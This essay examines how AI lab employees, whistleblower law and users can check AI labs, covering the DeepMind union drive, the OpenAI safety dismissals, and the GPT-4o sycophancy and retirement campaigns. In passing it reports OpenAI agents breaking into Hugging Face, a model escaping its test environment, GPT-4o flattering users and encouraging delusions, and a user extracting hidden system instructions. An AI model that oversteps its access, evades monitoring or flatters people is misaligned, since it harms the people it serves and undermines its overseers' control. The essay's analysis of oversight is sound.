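OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition almost immediately. OpenAI said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. Neither company's statement included a specific condition for slowing down or a role for employees in the decision. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials, although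 he could have done so without the petition.

A group counts as organised only if it can reward or punish the people it wants to influence. The signatories have no obvious way to penalise a company that endorses their request and then ignores it. They do have a public list of more than 1,200 colleagues across competing labs, which would be a good start for an organisation.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

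DeepMind's staff have seen what can happen to promises they cannot enforce. When Google bought the company in 2014, it agreed that the military would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Lovely recounts that the board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by raising salaries and share awards for them and their staff, and the founders stayed.

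The Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced in May 2026 that its members at DeepMind had held a vote on seeking recognition, and that 98 percent of the votes cast were in favour. Headlines said that DeepMind's workers had voted to unionise, but only existing union members took part. The union's statement, CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), gives the percentage without saying how many people voted. The organisers want Google to:

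- stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI;
- restore its promise on weapons and surveillance;
- create an independent body to oversee ethics;
- let individuals refuse to work on projects for moral reasons.

The CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them voluntarily. Google refused on 19 May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. That opened a window of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union.

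On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the staff ballot was coming soon. She writes that the union would represent 1,200 employees, while Nolan reported around 1,000 in May. The office may have grown since May, or the two figures may count slightly different groups.

Under *Statutory Recognition*, the official guidance for applications since 30 October 2026, the unions need a majority of the people who vote. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote anyway, since a union that won with a few hundred votes would have trouble threatening a strike. After accepting an application, the committee can't accept another from the same union for the same group of workers for three years.

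The process can also be slow. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025 and learned in June 2026 that it had failed, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). A delay that long might matter little to shop workers, but AI could be doing much more of DeepMind's research by the time a dispute there ended.

The same two unions had earlier campaigned across Google's British offices over complaints including mass layoffs, reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures, according to Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched*. The Central Arbitration Committee published its decisions on an application from that wider group in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025). DeepMind's organisers have instead put military contracts first, which may attract people who are happy with their pay but put off colleagues who don't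 mind the contracts.

Google agreed in November to let a third union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, days after a new law gave unions a right of access to workplaces (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Prospect hopes to win a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI.

### Whether staff can bargain over projects

DeepMind's managers argue that a recognised union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies the company takes on. They are mostly right about what the law requires. According to *Statutory Recognition*, compulsory bargaining covers only pay, hours and holidays, though employers must sometimes consult the union about training. In Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, the unions asked staff across Google UK to support bargaining on the same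 three subjects.

But Google is free to agree to more. American nurses have won agreements from hospitals to consult them on AI, and Boeing has offered its engineers a safety committee. The right to refuse work would probably be the easiest demand to get into an agreement, because it concerns what an individual employee has to do. An ethics body with power over contracts would be much harder to get. The union could also refuse to settle on pay until Google made concessions on projects, but its members would have to wait longer for their raises.

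A right to refuse might not change much by itself, since managers could give the work to somebody who doesn't object. The same problem exists between companies, as when Palantir took over Maven after Google withdrew. Refusal would start to matter if enough people with the same rare skill refused at once.

The union's programme is also narrower than AI safety, because it focuses on who uses the models. The two overlap somewhat. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind researcher who supported the union and then resigned, objected that the company's military contracts did not require human oversight of automated decisions that could kill people within seconds. If the union won an ethics body, it might later use it to raise other hazards, such as an agent that evades monitoring, but none of its four demands covers them.

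Liguori also made public a clause in DeepMind's contracts that barred researchers from ever disparaging the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now plans to amend it for existing contracts too. If it does, one departing researcher's disclosure will have led to a change that could help current employees speak up. Current employees told Steinhorn that the bad publicity had made managers more cautious about opposing the union, though organisers have an interest in believing this.

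### Research strikes

The organisers have considered "research strikes" if Google refuses their demands. According to Lovely, who quotes *The Guardian*, staff would hold back work likely to significantly improve products such as the Gemini assistant, while still making smaller updates so that nobody noticed.

A strike that halts only improvements to Gemini would have one big advantage over a nurses' strike, which can kill patients already in hospital. Gemini's users would keep the service they have, and staff could still work on safety fixes and urgent security problems.

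The secrecy is harder to defend. Google cannot give in to pressure it does not know about, and managers might blame slow progress on a failed research idea. British workers generally have legal protection against dismissal for striking only if their union balloted them first, so a secret slowdown would expose them to punishment without giving them much bargaining power. An announced strike, with a list of which work would stop and which would continue, would make more sense.

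### How much leverage lab employees have

Researchers who can train the most capable models are scarce, and the best have received pay packages worth as much as a billion dollars. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind worries about losing people and has not made layoffs in years. His account is compatible with that of the Google employees who say layoffs have weakened them, because a leading researcher is much harder to replace than an ordinary software engineer.

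Workers with scarce skills can still be dismissed, as American air traffic controllers were when they went on strike in 1981. OpenAI's employees got their chief executive back in 2023 by threatening to leave together, but Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they would have lost relatively little by leaving. Other labs may be less willing to hire an employee who walks out over safety, because they may dislike her demands even if they want her skills.

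Share awards make walking out more expensive, because labs commonly pay staff partly in shares or options that vest over several years, and people who leave early lose the unvested portion. Staff with large holdings also have a reason to want fast growth and an early product launch. Google's response to the attempted breakaway in 2017 suggests that companies understand how well share awards discourage staff from leaving. A union contract could let shares keep vesting during a strike, but employees would have to win that contract first.

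Immigration rules add another risk in the United States. About two thirds of the top AI researchers there studied in other countries, according to *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal for a collective work stoppage. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, but someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. A sympathetic non-profit could hire some of these visa holders outside the annual visa cap if it had real work for them.

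American labour law gives lab employees limited help in organising. It does not protect supervisors, who include many of the executives and some of the team leaders who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Whether a project leader counts as a supervisor depends on powers such as hiring, disciplining and using independent judgement to direct people. Employers can also permanently replace workers who strike over economic demands, but not those who strike over an unfair labour practice. Only 3.7 percent of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, so few lab employees have colleagues who know how to run one.

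Employees may also lose their leverage to the systems they build. Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code by June 2026, according to Axios. People still have to choose research directions and check results, but a lab whose agents do most of the routine work could probably withstand a longer strike. For a while, automation might instead increase employees' leverage, since an engineer who supervises dozens of agents is harder to do without than one who writes code alone. Lovely expects researchers to lose their power before other workers do if labs automate AI research, and DeepMind's organisers give the same reason for unionising now.

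Liguori thinks labs could not withstand a strike because their models need constant maintenance. That may be true of a long strike across a whole lab. A walkout by 1,200 people in London would hurt Google badly, but the company has AI researchers elsewhere, and rivals would keep working.

### Whether a union would make a lab more cautious

All this assumes that employees want more caution than their managers. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk, argued about this in two threads from around 2023. The opening post of one, *Unions for AI safety?*, proposes a union that bargains with several labs at once. Workers at competing labs could then demand the same precautions, so no company would fall behind by agreeing to them.

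The first commenter to reply doubted that workers would be more cautious than their bosses or shareholders. Another recalled reports that people had left Google for OpenAI because they found Google too slow. Researchers may enjoy working on the newest technology and own shares that gain value if it succeeds. In the other thread, *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, one participant thought, from only a few conversations with employees at major labs, that they were less concerned about safety than their managers.

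The best argument on the other side is that employees without shares have more reason to be careful than the owners do. The company takes most of the profit from releasing a powerful model, while everyone shares the danger. These employees get little of the profit and could also lose their jobs to the model. Job security, an ordinary aim of union contracts, would make it easier for them to report problems. But this argument applies much better to contractors who moderate content than to researchers with several million dollars in shares.

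The writer who proposed the union answered that it would slow the company down even if workers were no more cautious than managers, because the company would have to negotiate with it. This is only partly convincing. A union can delay a release it considers dangerous, but it could also delay a safety measure that threatened its members' jobs or privacy. Pilots' unions have sometimes had to weigh safety against these interests.

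*Pacing the Frontier* supports another worry from the forum, that other labs will have fewer people who care about safety if those people move to the lab that seems most careful. Anthropic's staff signed the petition at about five times the rate of Google's. This does not prove that cautious people have gathered at Anthropic, because its leaders already agreed with the petition and their support may have encouraged staff to sign. But the figures do suggest that a safety union could be easiest to form where it would have the fewest disagreements with management.

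The answer also depends on the issue. The organisers of the DeepMind drive clearly want stricter limits on military work than their managers do, but that is little evidence of whether they would vote to delay the next version of Gemini.

One participant suggested avoiding the problem with an association called Machine Learning Workers for Responsible AI, which people at any lab could join. It would not need a majority at any one company, and it could work across borders. Its members would lack the legal protection of a union, so it would depend on public support to deter labs from firing them. The anaesthetists made a lot of progress without collective bargaining, but AI researchers have no body that can set standards for their whole profession.

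### A pledge to stop work together

The proposal for a work stoppage tries to solve a different problem. A researcher who stops alone gives up her pay and changes almost nothing, so she keeps working even if she would gladly stop together with everyone else. The author suggests first surveying employees to see what they would accept, and then opening a website where each could make a conditional promise:

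1. The researcher signs with her real name and proves that she works at a leading lab.
2. The website publishes the number of signatures at each lab, but not the names of the signatories or the labs.
3. If at least *N* people sign at every lab on the list, the website publishes the names.
4. Everyone who signed then stops work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

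The author leaves *N* and *K* open and suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek. The inspiration came partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped trying to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, because they feared a catastrophe.

The condition protects researchers from stopping alone, but it lets the least willing lab block the pledge. If *N* were 100, a thousand signatures at Anthropic would have no effect while DeepSeek had 99. The author recognises that Chinese researchers might face more government scrutiny and worse consequences than losing a job. Leaving them out would make the pledge easier to trigger, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China.

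If *N* is low, a stoppage might hardly slow the lab unless it included the most important researchers. A hundred people, for example, are under 2 percent of Anthropic's staff. One commenter also wondered whether progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case even a large stoppage would achieve less.

Keeping the names secret would be difficult too. The people running the website would know who had signed and would have to keep the names from employers, as NASA does with its safety reports. Every method considered for verifying a work email address carried some risk. A leak would be much more damaging than one from a reporting scheme, because it would show employers which of their staff had promised to stop work. Even employees who raise concerns without threatening to stop work have reason to be careful, as the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024 argued and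 OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggested to many of their colleagues.

The author expects the pledge to be useful even if it never takes effect. If many researchers signed, that would show they are willing to risk their jobs, which is more than a signature on *Pacing the Frontier* shows. A low count would supposedly strengthen the case for regulation by showing that researchers will not restrain the industry themselves, but politicians could just as easily conclude that the people who know AI best are not very worried. The survey could help clarify this by asking people why they refused to sign. The author was not in a position to lead the project and offered it to anyone willing to take it on.

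## The OpenAI dismissals and whistleblower law for AI employees

A researcher who joined a pledge to stop work would risk her salary and the shares she had not yet received. In 2024 the public learned that people leaving OpenAI could also lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who resigned that spring, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by declining to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May. Sam Altman said that he had not known about the threat to vested shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Within days the company dropped the threat and released most former employees from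 the agreements.

Press coverage achieved this, and the law gave Kokotajlo very little help. Hirschman treated leaving and complaining as two separate responses to a failing organisation, but these agreements stopped people from complaining even after they had left.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Six of them signed anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to:

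- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop threatening people's vested pay over it;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- let staff discuss risks openly, so long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

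Platformer objected that the signatories accused OpenAI of recklessness but gave few details. The complaint was fair, though the signatories were still bound by confidentiality agreements, which gave them a reason to be vague.

The second request is close to what NASA provides for pilots. The fourth was bound to be the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide for herself when the other channels had failed.

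Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired that April, gave his version of events the same month. *OpenAI #8*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses his account. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a document about safety and security with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He thought this was normal at the company. OpenAI regarded it as a leak and denied that it had fired him for raising security concerns. Two years later, OpenAI was in a similar dispute with three more of its researchers.

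### Three dismissals in autumn 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records for six days. METR published its report in late August. On 12 September Altman promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.

In the week of 28 September OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and before joining OpenAI he had helped found Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had coined the term "pacing", later used in the title of *Pacing the Frontier*.

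*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI initially said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It called these a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

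The three describe quite different events.

Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, which largely means being able to read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his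 managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

Wang says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

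All three deny giving *The Information* the material for its September article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to agree limits on models that are hard to monitor.

OpenAI has not publicly answered these accounts in detail. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. But NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that such work was part of the case against the dismissed employees. METR declined to comment.

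Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the findings of its investigation. The public does not know which policies the three dismissed employees allegedly broke, exactly what information they shared or who received it. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them.

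It is therefore impossible to judge whether OpenAI had good grounds. A company may have legitimate reasons not to publish details about its former staff or its secrets, but those reasons do not explain why OpenAI would withhold the charge from Korbak himself, if his account is right. The union for Boeing's engineers can take a dismissal to an outside arbitrator, who would hear the company's evidence in private. OpenAI's employees have no union to do this for them.

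### The recommendations and what came of them

In their letter, Korbak and colleagues recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside safety auditors within the company, avoid developments that make advanced models harder to monitor, and protect open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. As part of the last recommendation, they asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organisations.

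An unnamed research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. In mid-November the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR.

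Their fear that colleagues would stay silent is harder to check, because people who have become afraid to speak rarely say so. Wang wrote that employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

Representative Greg Casar said of the dismissals that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on models in place until there was independent oversight.

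### What written rules could have settled

The simplest of the missing rules is the one in Korbak's case, where OpenAI had decided who would talk to METR but apparently not what he could say. The letter describes internal policies as "being developed in real time" during the investigation. Before the evaluators arrived, the company could have listed what its contact could share freely (such as records of what the agents did), what needed approval (such as details of unreleased models), and what he could never share. Korbak and OpenAI could then both have identified any rule he broke. The company could also have named someone to decide unclear requests within a day.

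Such rules have drawbacks. Korbak and colleagues thought close communication was essential to building trust with the evaluators, and an investigator learns less if every answer goes through a lawyer. A better arrangement would leave ordinary conversation unrestricted and require approval only for documents and a short list of sensitive subjects.

Balesni's work with other companies needed a separate rule because he was not helping an invited evaluator. He edited his own documents before sending them out, whereas pilots leave the editing to NASA's staff. If a colleague with authority had approved each document, OpenAI could hardly have blamed Balesni later for its contents.

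Of the three accounts, Wang's is the closest to a typical aviation report, in which somebody makes a mistake, notices it and promptly admits it, though it has little to do with evaluators. Once an airline's reporting committee accepts such a report, the airline cannot use it to discipline the pilot. If OpenAI had made a similar promise, Wang's message to the executive would have counted in her favour, provided the company had no other evidence that she had opened the email on purpose.

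No scheme of this kind would protect a deliberate leak. Airline programmes also exclude knowing violations, but a committee that includes the union and the regulator decides which reports to exclude. OpenAI investigated, judged and dismissed the three employees itself.

### What the law covers

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, as saying that California law generally protects employees who disclose information to the government, law enforcement or others within their company. Bullock knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

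He has a point, because anyone can found a safety organisation, and a lab's secrets could reach its rivals or a foreign government through one. But this argument is weaker for evaluators that the lab has invited in and bound to confidentiality. A law could protect disclosures to those evaluators without protecting disclosures to everyone.

The most specific law now in force in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create a federal equivalent. In the European Union, the general Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

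| | California's SB 53 | Grassley's federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025, still a bill in August 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| **Who is protected** | Employees of the biggest developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | People who work on AI for private companies | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection |
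| **What they can report** | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law | A breach of the AI Act, including a suspected or likely one |
| **Who can receive it** | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or managers | The employer's reporting channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
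| **Remedies** | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation | Set by national law, which must offer full compensation and temporary relief |

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment covers contractors as well as employees, and Sayidali and colleagues thought it had the best chance of reaching a vote. It was still pending when they wrote in August. They also mention whistleblower protections in a broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

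None of these would clearly have protected Korbak or Balesni for talking to METR, an outside evaluator, because it is not a public authority. SB 53 might help if they could prove that an internal warning about a catastrophic risk contributed to OpenAI's decision to dismiss them. OpenAI would then have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough

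SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must be a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who realised before July that a model might break out of its test environment, and who warned the government. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and there is no sign that it cost close to a billion dollars. The employee could argue that the same weakness might lead to something much worse next time, but a court might not agree. Her case would be stronger if OpenAI had also broken one of the duties in SB 53, for instance by ignoring its own published safety framework.

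The federal bill would suit her better. Its standard of a "substantial and specific" danger has protected federal government employees for decades, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. Employees of private companies currently have only a patchwork of laws. Most federal protections are tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most states, with New York an exception, protect only people who report illegal acts.

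Under EU law she would need to connect the danger to a breach. The AI Act makes this easier by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a known escape route could be a breach. The European AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel that lets it ask follow-up questions. The channel's weakness, as in aviation in 1975, is that the body receiving the reports also enforces the rules, although it would fine the company and not the engineer.

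DeepMind's researchers in London are outside the EU. British law protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is a danger to somebody's health or safety, if they think the disclosure is in the public interest. The danger need not involve a breach of the law. The law also overrides any contract that would stop workers from making a protected disclosure.

### Gaps in the protection

SB 53 protects a narrow group that excludes contractors. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents may not qualify either, even if she is the first to see a problem.

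The federal proposals are better in several ways. They would protect an employee who reasonably believes there is a danger, even if she is wrong, and would stop companies from using clauses signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. But Sayidali and two colleagues argue that the proposals would not address all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. Koch, one of those colleagues, founded a group that supports AI whistleblowers, so he is an advocate as well as an expert.

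Money is one of those pressures. Doubling an employee's lost wages may not compensate her for much of what she loses at a lab that pays largely in shares, unless a court counts the shares too. American securities law offers a possible model. It forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the regulator, and whistleblowers can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties in a successful large case. Grassley's bill contains no such reward, and a share of a penalty would be of little use to someone who warned about a danger before anyone had broken the law.

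Proof is probably a bigger problem. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her objections. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that everyone still at the company takes a message from the uncertainty itself. Putting the burden of proof on the employer, as SB 53 partly does, helps employees once a case reaches court, but few can predict how theirs would go.

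### A promise before the event

A pilot who reports an honest mistake to NASA can read the FAA's terms before deciding to file. An engineer relying on whistleblower law must guess whether her job is covered, whether the danger is serious enough, whether she has chosen the right recipient and whether she could later prove why she lost her job. If she guesses right, she may win her job back after months or years. In the meantime she has no salary and may lose unvested shares or a work visa.

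The difference matters most for small problems. Someone who believes a model could kill thousands of people may speak up even without legal protection, but someone who saw an agent ignore one instruction, or who gave it the wrong permissions, will not risk her career to report it. Yet a reporting scheme needs thousands of these small reports to show a pattern.

Copying aviation's promise would take more than action by the regulator, though. AI engineers fear dismissal rather than the loss of a licence, so the promise has to bind their employer, as it does in the airlines' joint programmes. Congress could require such a promise by law, but it would have to define an honest mistake for work that changes every few months.

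SB 53 contains a small part of a reporting scheme. It requires large developers to give covered safety staff an anonymous internal channel, update each reporter monthly on the investigation, and brief their officers and directors at least quarterly. Pilots who write to NASA get no monthly updates. But the reports stay inside the lab, so other labs learn nothing from them. Anonymity may also offer little protection when only five people knew about the problem. Removing names from the reports would not help much either, so a promise of immunity matters more for AI labs than for airlines.

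### When a confidential report is not enough

Confidential reporting works badly when the people in charge already know about the danger and have decided to accept it. The FAA inspectors who exposed Southwest's overdue inspections needed to name their supervisors, hand over documents and answer questions from Congress, none of which they could have done through a report without names.

An AI whistleblower can likewise give officials evidence to open an investigation. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents on about 1 October 2026, near the time of the dismissals. Under SB 53, a safety employee who reasonably believed OpenAI had broken the Act could take documents to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully enforce a contract forbidding this.

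Kokotajlo's concern in 2024 also did not suit a confidential scheme. He objected to the direction of the whole company, and he wanted the public to know who was objecting and why. De-identifying his warning would have removed much of its force, and OpenAI's leaders had already heard it.

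## Heavy users and paid raters of AI systems

A user who criticises an AI lab risks at most a closed account, while an engineer who works there can lose her job and her shares. Users also try things that no tester would think of. But they cannot see the lab's training data or internal tests, and they may want something other than safety. The history of GPT-4o, OpenAI's default model for most ChatGPT users from May 2024 until August 2025, clearly shows these advantages and limits.

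### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, the model answered that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by To Vima. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas.

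OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly frank account of how user ratings may have made a ChatGPT update more flattering. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, it added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this score could reward flattery. OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

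Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has expert staff who chat with each model before launch. Some of them said this one "felt" slightly off, though they did not report sycophancy specifically. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the model because of the good test results and user feedback, despite the expert testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

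Users soon posted examples of the flattery online. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. One user, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the fix and compared them, according to Fortune (2025).

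Users therefore helped cause the problem and then helped expose it. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked one answer, while a written complaint can explain why an answer people like is still bad for them. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to:

- block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the measurements look good;
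- give more weight to staff who test models by hand;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- test for sycophancy, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

These changes are sensible, but they are self-imposed commitments, and users cannot check whether OpenAI keeps them. The restored version was also still sycophantic, according to the *Journal*.

Flattery is also unusually hard for its victims to report, because someone whose delusion a chatbot is encouraging may think the conversation is going well. Most of the people who exposed the April update found it ridiculous.

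### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users protested that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that the industry had mostly judged new models by their test scores and had thought little about what people lose when a new model replaces one they rely on for work or companionship.

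*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English posts from the first days of the protest. About 13 percent described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 percent described an emotional attachment to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about the typical user.

The campaign continued for more than a year, as the Chinese technology site 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) recounts.

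| Date | What campaigners did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Protested on X and Reddit | OpenAI restored the model for subscribers |
| September and October 2025 | Objected when ChatGPT moved sensitive conversations to another model; filled a livestream with questions | The switching continued; Sam Altman said GPT-4o would stay for the time being |
| January and February 2026 | Revived a petition, cancelled subscriptions, held a vigil outside OpenAI's office | OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February |
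| July 2026 | Asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or at least not to delete them | No reply by October |

The main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. A separate one asking for the weights had 472, and just over thirty people attended the vigil.

The campaigners had a programme and acted together, but they had little power to punish OpenAI. In August they had surprised the company by protesting about a model that had been the default until that day. By January only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026). Campaigners fairly objected that this percentage included free users, who could not choose the model, but the number of people was still small for OpenAI. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* puts it at roughly 800,000. If all of them had cancelled a $20 subscription, OpenAI would have lost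 about $16 million a month, which it could afford.

### Where the campaign and safety conflicted

OpenAI's announcement attributed GPT-4o's retirement to low use and improvements in newer models, and did not mention safety. But people briefed on internal meetings told the *Journal* that officials also found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered breakdowns, or in at least one case had killed someone else. The lawsuits' claims are allegations. A support group, the Human Line Project, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. That is worrying, though one would expect many cases to involve the model most people were using.

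Many campaigners opposed the safeguards as well as the retirement. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used an AI model to classify posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 21 percent objected to changes in how the model behaved, such as moving sensitive conversations to another model. Wu has not finished checking the classifications, so the figure is approximate. The demands in the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) included a "Safety Waiver" and publication of the weights. If the weights were public, OpenAI would be unable to add a safeguard to every copy or withdraw the model.

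The campaigners had some safety grounds for their objections. One man told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. In the campaign's survey of 604 people, 79 percent of those who used the model as an accessibility aid said that the switching made it harder or impossible to use. Some said the switching led them to avoid ChatGPT during a crisis. A survey by campaigners cannot show how common this is, but a safeguard that drives people away when they most need help is a hazard, and OpenAI would want to know about it. The press release makes this useful report hard to find among accusations of "strategic theft". It also claims that Lai proved the revolt was mathematically predictable, but Lai reported only associations and warned against reading them as causes.

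*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, users' strong support for a model is poor evidence that it is good for them, a further difficulty that pilots and nurses do not have.

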